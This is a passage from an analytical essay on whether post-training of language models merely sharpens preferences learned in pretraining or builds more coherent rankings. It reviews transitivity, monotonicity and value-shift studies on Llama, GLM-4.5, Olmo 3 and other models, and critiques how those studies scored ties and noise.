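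The precedent supports the idea that post-training rescales confidence, but it doesn't show that post-training preserves the order of answers. Calibration is averaged over many questions, so post-training could change the favoured answer on some of them and a single temperature could still bring average confidence back into line with accuracy. Preferences between outcomes also have no correct answers, so researchers can't choose a temperature by matching confidence to accuracy.

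### Transitivity in ten Llama models

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested five base models from Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the chat or instruct version of each. It was a smaller study by the team that later ran the 2026 temperature experiments on Tversky's gambles. As in the later study, the models chose between pairs of gambles from five sets of five, presented in six formats. The team sampled twenty answers per pair, using ten random seeds and both orders of the gambles.

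The team calculated two Bayes factors for each language model, set and format. One compared weak stochastic transitivity with a statistical model that allows any choice probabilities, and the other compared the mixture of rankings with that same statistical model. They counted a Bayes factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence of a violation and one above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity.

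Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors indicated a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The base models had none in 300 tests.

Sharper choices could produce this pattern even if post-training does not damage coherence, because choices close enough to 50/50 always fit a mixture of rankings. Song and colleagues note that with five options, about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities fit a mixture and about 12% satisfy weak transitivity. If all sets are equally likely before seeing the answers, the Bayes factor for either condition is the probability that it holds after seeing the answers, divided by the probability that it held before. The table gives approximate Bayes factors for two simulated choosers with twenty answers per pair.

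| Chooser | Bayes factor for a mixture | Bayes factor for weak transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Splits 10–10 on every pair | 19 | 1 |
| Follows one ranking in every answer | 2 | 8.5 |

A chooser with no preferences gets strong support for the mixture model, while one with a perfect, deterministic ranking gets an inconclusive result. A base model that always picks the first gamble would also split its choices 10–10, because the study pooled the two presentation orders. The lack of violations in the base models is therefore weak evidence that they had coherent preferences.

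The same calculation may explain a second finding. The mixture model consistently did best for the base models, but results varied for the chat and instruct models, and weak transitivity did better overall for Llama 3 70B Instruct. Sharper choices would shift the comparison in that direction.

Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the models' answers more variable, which could explain why the best-fitting model varied. More variable answers to the same prompt would make the mixture test easier to pass, so the added variability can't explain the ten mixture violations. Sharpening can expose a hidden majority cycle but can't create one, so the single violation of weak transitivity is harder to attribute to it.

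### Ladders of graded outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) provides the most striking contrast between a base model and its post-trained version. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder from worst to best. One ladder runs from a human feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to a human feeling happier than ever before. After checks by people and GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders.

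Each of the seven steps on a ladder was compared with the same 30 outcomes. For each ladder and comparison outcome, the seven win rates form a curve, so a model produces 3,000 curves. A curve is strictly monotone if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. A second measure, isotonic R², is the share of a curve's variation that the closest monotone curve explains. A third, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, checks for a statistically significant rising trend.

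The study covered 16 configurations, including the base version of GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also tested the post-trained version, GLM-4.5-Hybrid.

| Measure | GLM-4.5 Base | GLM-4.5-Hybrid, reasoning off | Mean of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly monotone curves | 10.1% | 79.5% | 59.5% |
| Isotonic R² | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| Curves with a significant rising trend | 87.4% | 79.1% | 77.2% |
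| Held-out prediction (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.942 | 0.918 |

The last row comes from a regression that uses the step on the ladder and the comparison outcome to predict the model's choices. AUC is the chance that the regression gives a higher probability to a case where the model chose the ladder outcome than to one where the model did not.

The base model has the worst score of the 16 on strict monotonicity and the second best on isotonic R². If post-training had created the model's sensitivity to better and worse outcomes, the base model should have done badly on both.

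### How the ladder study scored ties

Much of the difference in strict monotonicity may come from how the researchers recorded the choices. They read the base model's log-probabilities, but asked the other models for answers at a temperature of zero, ten times in each order. At that setting, a model that answers without reasoning almost always gives the same answer every time in a given order, so its win rate is usually 0, 0.5 or 1. Ties count as monotone, but log-probabilities rarely produce exact ties, so even a tiny dip can make the base model's curve count as non-monotone.

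Suppose a model picks the seven steps of a ladder over a comparison outcome with probabilities of 41%, 44%, 46%, 45%, 49%, 52% and 55%, whatever the order of the options. The curve is not monotone because it dips from 46% to 45%. At a temperature of zero, the same model always picks the comparison outcome over the first five steps and always picks the last two steps over the comparison outcome, so the curve passes the monotonicity test.

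The share of monotone curves expected by chance also differs between the two models. Seven distinct probabilities in random order would form a monotone curve one time in 5,040. A model that settled each of the seven steps by one coin toss and repeated the result would produce a monotone curve 6.3% of the time, because 8 of the 128 possible patterns never fall. If Ajayi and colleagues applied the test directly to the base model's probabilities, the model's rate of 10.1% is far above chance.

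The two measures disagree because of the size of the reversals. The example curve with the small dip has an isotonic R² above 0.99. If a near-deterministic model's results over seven steps are loss, loss, loss, win, loss, win, win, the single reversal lowers R² to 0.71. The base model's scores suggest frequent small reversals around a steady trend, while the post-trained model probably has fewer but larger ones. The base model's lower AUC is consistent with this, since mixed choices are harder to predict.

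An appendix gives a different explanation, which is that the base model has a strong trend in the wrong direction and the isotonic measure takes the better of a rising and a falling fit. That conflicts with the result of the trend test, which detects only rising trends and was positive for 87.4% of the base model's curves. Unless one of the figures is wrong, small reversals are the more plausible explanation.

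Flat curves also affect the post-trained models' scores. A model that always prefers the comparison outcome, however good the ladder outcome becomes, passes the monotonicity test with seven ties. Such a preference may be coherent, but it makes the test easy to pass. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 had the highest monotonicity score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant rising trend. So at least 22% of its curves were monotone without a detectable rise, and most of these were probably flat.

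In the three GPT-5.4 models, turning reasoning on raised monotonicity by 17 to 33 percentage points and lowered the share of significant trends by 9 to 12 points. Some of the gain that Ajayi and colleagues attribute to reasoning could therefore come from flatter curves. In GLM-4.5-Hybrid, reasoning lowered monotonicity from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures can't be noise because the models choose decisively on each trial, with win rates near 0 or 1. But at a temperature of zero, a model with a 51% preference would also produce such win rates. They also argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas monotonicity without reasoning averaged 68% for life and species but 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. However, noise disrupts monotonicity more when the steps of a ladder are closer in value, so its effect could differ between subjects. These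 averages also rest on only four ladders, three ladders and one ladder, respectively.

The post-trained models are still not fully coherent. They chose the better of two steps on the same ladder 90.8% to 99.4% of the time, so they generally recognised the intended order, but many of their curves still fell at some point. A fall from a clear win to a clear loss at a temperature of zero is a real contradiction, although both preferences may be weak. The base model has no published score for comparisons within a ladder, so it is unclear how well it recognised the order.

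A fair comparison would need little new data. The researchers could read GLM-4.5-Hybrid's log-odds and score both models the same way. This would remove the problem, because sharpness doesn't affect strict monotonicity in exact log-odds. Multiplying seven numbers by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. Alternatively, the researchers could convert the base model's log-probabilities into the choices it would make at temperature zero.

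### Base models as mixtures of characters

The MINT laboratory's slides for the study, *Incoherent Values?*, conclude that more post-training seems to make models more coherent. They also describe the base model's score as strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of many possible personas and that post-training selects from them. On this view, a base model can continue a text as many different characters, each with its own values.

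The ladder result does not follow from that view alone. If every persona has coherent values and agrees that higher steps are better, each persona's chance of choosing the ladder outcome over a fixed alternative never falls as the steps get higher. The average of those chances can't fall either, so a fixed mixture of such personas would pass the monotonicity test. Reversals would occur only if the personas disagreed about the order of the steps, or if the wording of each step changed which persona answered.

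The second possibility is realistic, since the seven versions of an outcome can differ greatly in length and style. MINT could test it by rewording each step in several ways and averaging the log-odds. Any reversals that disappeared would have come from the wording, while any that remained would be a more stable inconsistency in the base model for post-training to remove.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

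The published checkpoints of Olmo 3 allow a more detailed comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for the Think version used about 100,000 prompts in maths, coding, instruction following and general chat. It also reports that stopping early was important for DPO, and that the learning rate and amount of data were chosen by performance on an evaluation suite. The sharpness of the model's preferences therefore depends partly on settings chosen for other reasons.

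*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports a μ-decisiveness of 61.3 for the final 32-billion-parameter Instruct checkpoint and 33.2 for the final Think checkpoint, both without added training. These scores correspond to average fitted splits of about 81–19 and 67–33. Both models started from the same mid-trained checkpoint, so different post-training can lead to very different scores.

The evidence doesn't yet show that Instruct has more coherent preferences. The paper reports odd results from using token probabilities to measure the Think models' factual beliefs, and gives Olmo's chat format and its use of thinking tokens as the suspected cause. It avoids comparing those results between checkpoints for this reason. The preference scores may have the same problem, since they also come from token probabilities. The preference comparison also begins after supervised fine-tuning, so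 it doesn't show how the base model chose.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested Olmo 3 at the same stages on choices between gambles. It fitted prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, to the choices and found no systematic variation due to DPO or the final reinforcement learning stage. This suggests that most of the models' attitudes to risk came from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

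However, two of the fitted parameters, which appear to set how sharply choices respond to differences in value, do change. In the 7-billion-parameter Think model, when the prompt left the odds implicit, they rose from 21.7 and 10.6 after fine-tuning to 1,000 and 824 after DPO. The size of the increase is unreliable, because exactly 1,000 recurs across several models and is probably a limit set by the fitting software. But an increase is what we would expect if DPO made choices sharper.

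### Evidence that post-training changes the ranking

Other studies show that post-training can change what a model prefers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) fine-tuned versions of a model on different mixtures of politically opposed data. On questions covered in training, the versions with mixture settings of 0, 0.5 and 1 had agreement scores of 0.00, 0.51 and 0.98. The paper classified these versions as Republican, neutral and Democratic. A larger scale factor alone can't produce opposite preferences from the same starting model.

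The researchers then trained these three versions further using fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO, each at eleven mixture settings, which gave 99 checkpoints. Another 198 went through DPO and GRPO in one order or the other. Some checkpoints ended up with the same political preference despite very different data in the last stage, so that stage did not always determine the final preference. For instance, after one sequence of fine-tuning and DPO, GRPO at a setting of 0 led to the same group as GRPO at 0.8 to 1.

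Ordinary instruction tuning, which doesn't aim at a political position, gives more mixed results. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruct models on conflicts between a person's own preference and a cultural norm. Instruction tuning moved Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen towards allowing the personal preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm. The paper concludes that post-training can amplify different social priorities.

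Sharpening could explain those shifts if each base model already leaned in the direction it later moved. It could not explain a shift across the 50% line, or a lean that weakened while the model's other choices became sharper. The regression therefore needs log-odds for individual pairs, not just an average for each model.

### Rescaling or new structure

The case for rescaling rests mainly on the calibration results, with some support from GLM-4.5. Adjusting a single temperature corrected much of the overconfidence that preference training caused, and the base model's tendency to choose an outcome already rose almost monotonically with the outcome's quality. If this is right, post-training makes an order learned in pretraining visible in single answers. Song and colleagues' results are also compatible with this explanation, although their base models may instead have had no preferences to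 sharpen.

Post-training could instead make the preferences themselves more coherent, because rewarding particular outcomes can replace circular preferences with a ranking. Training can also target coherence directly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Before this fine-tuning, when the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the action implied by their stated beliefs. Fine-tuning reduced these contradictions in every model. In the three strongest cases, models that reasoned before answering misapplied the stated payoffs on fewer than 2% of items with familiar framings.

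Sharpening alone probably doesn't explain that improvement, because it would make a model repeat its wrong decisions more reliably. But the six models were trained on the consistency that was later measured, and all of them had already been through ordinary post-training. The experiment therefore shows that training can build this kind of coherence, but not that developers' usual post-training methods build it for preferences between outcomes.

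The evidence is strongest for the view that post-training's effect differs by subject. Training can change the ranking where it rewards a particular answer. On subjects it does not cover, such as a choice between a kayak and $10, rescaling is the simpler explanation for sharper choices, but nobody has yet shown that it is correct. Rescaling predicts a slope well above 1, small residuals and an unchanged cyclic share on those pairs. If post-training builds a more general structure, the cyclic share should fall on those pairs too, even after correcting for noise in the base model's log-odds.
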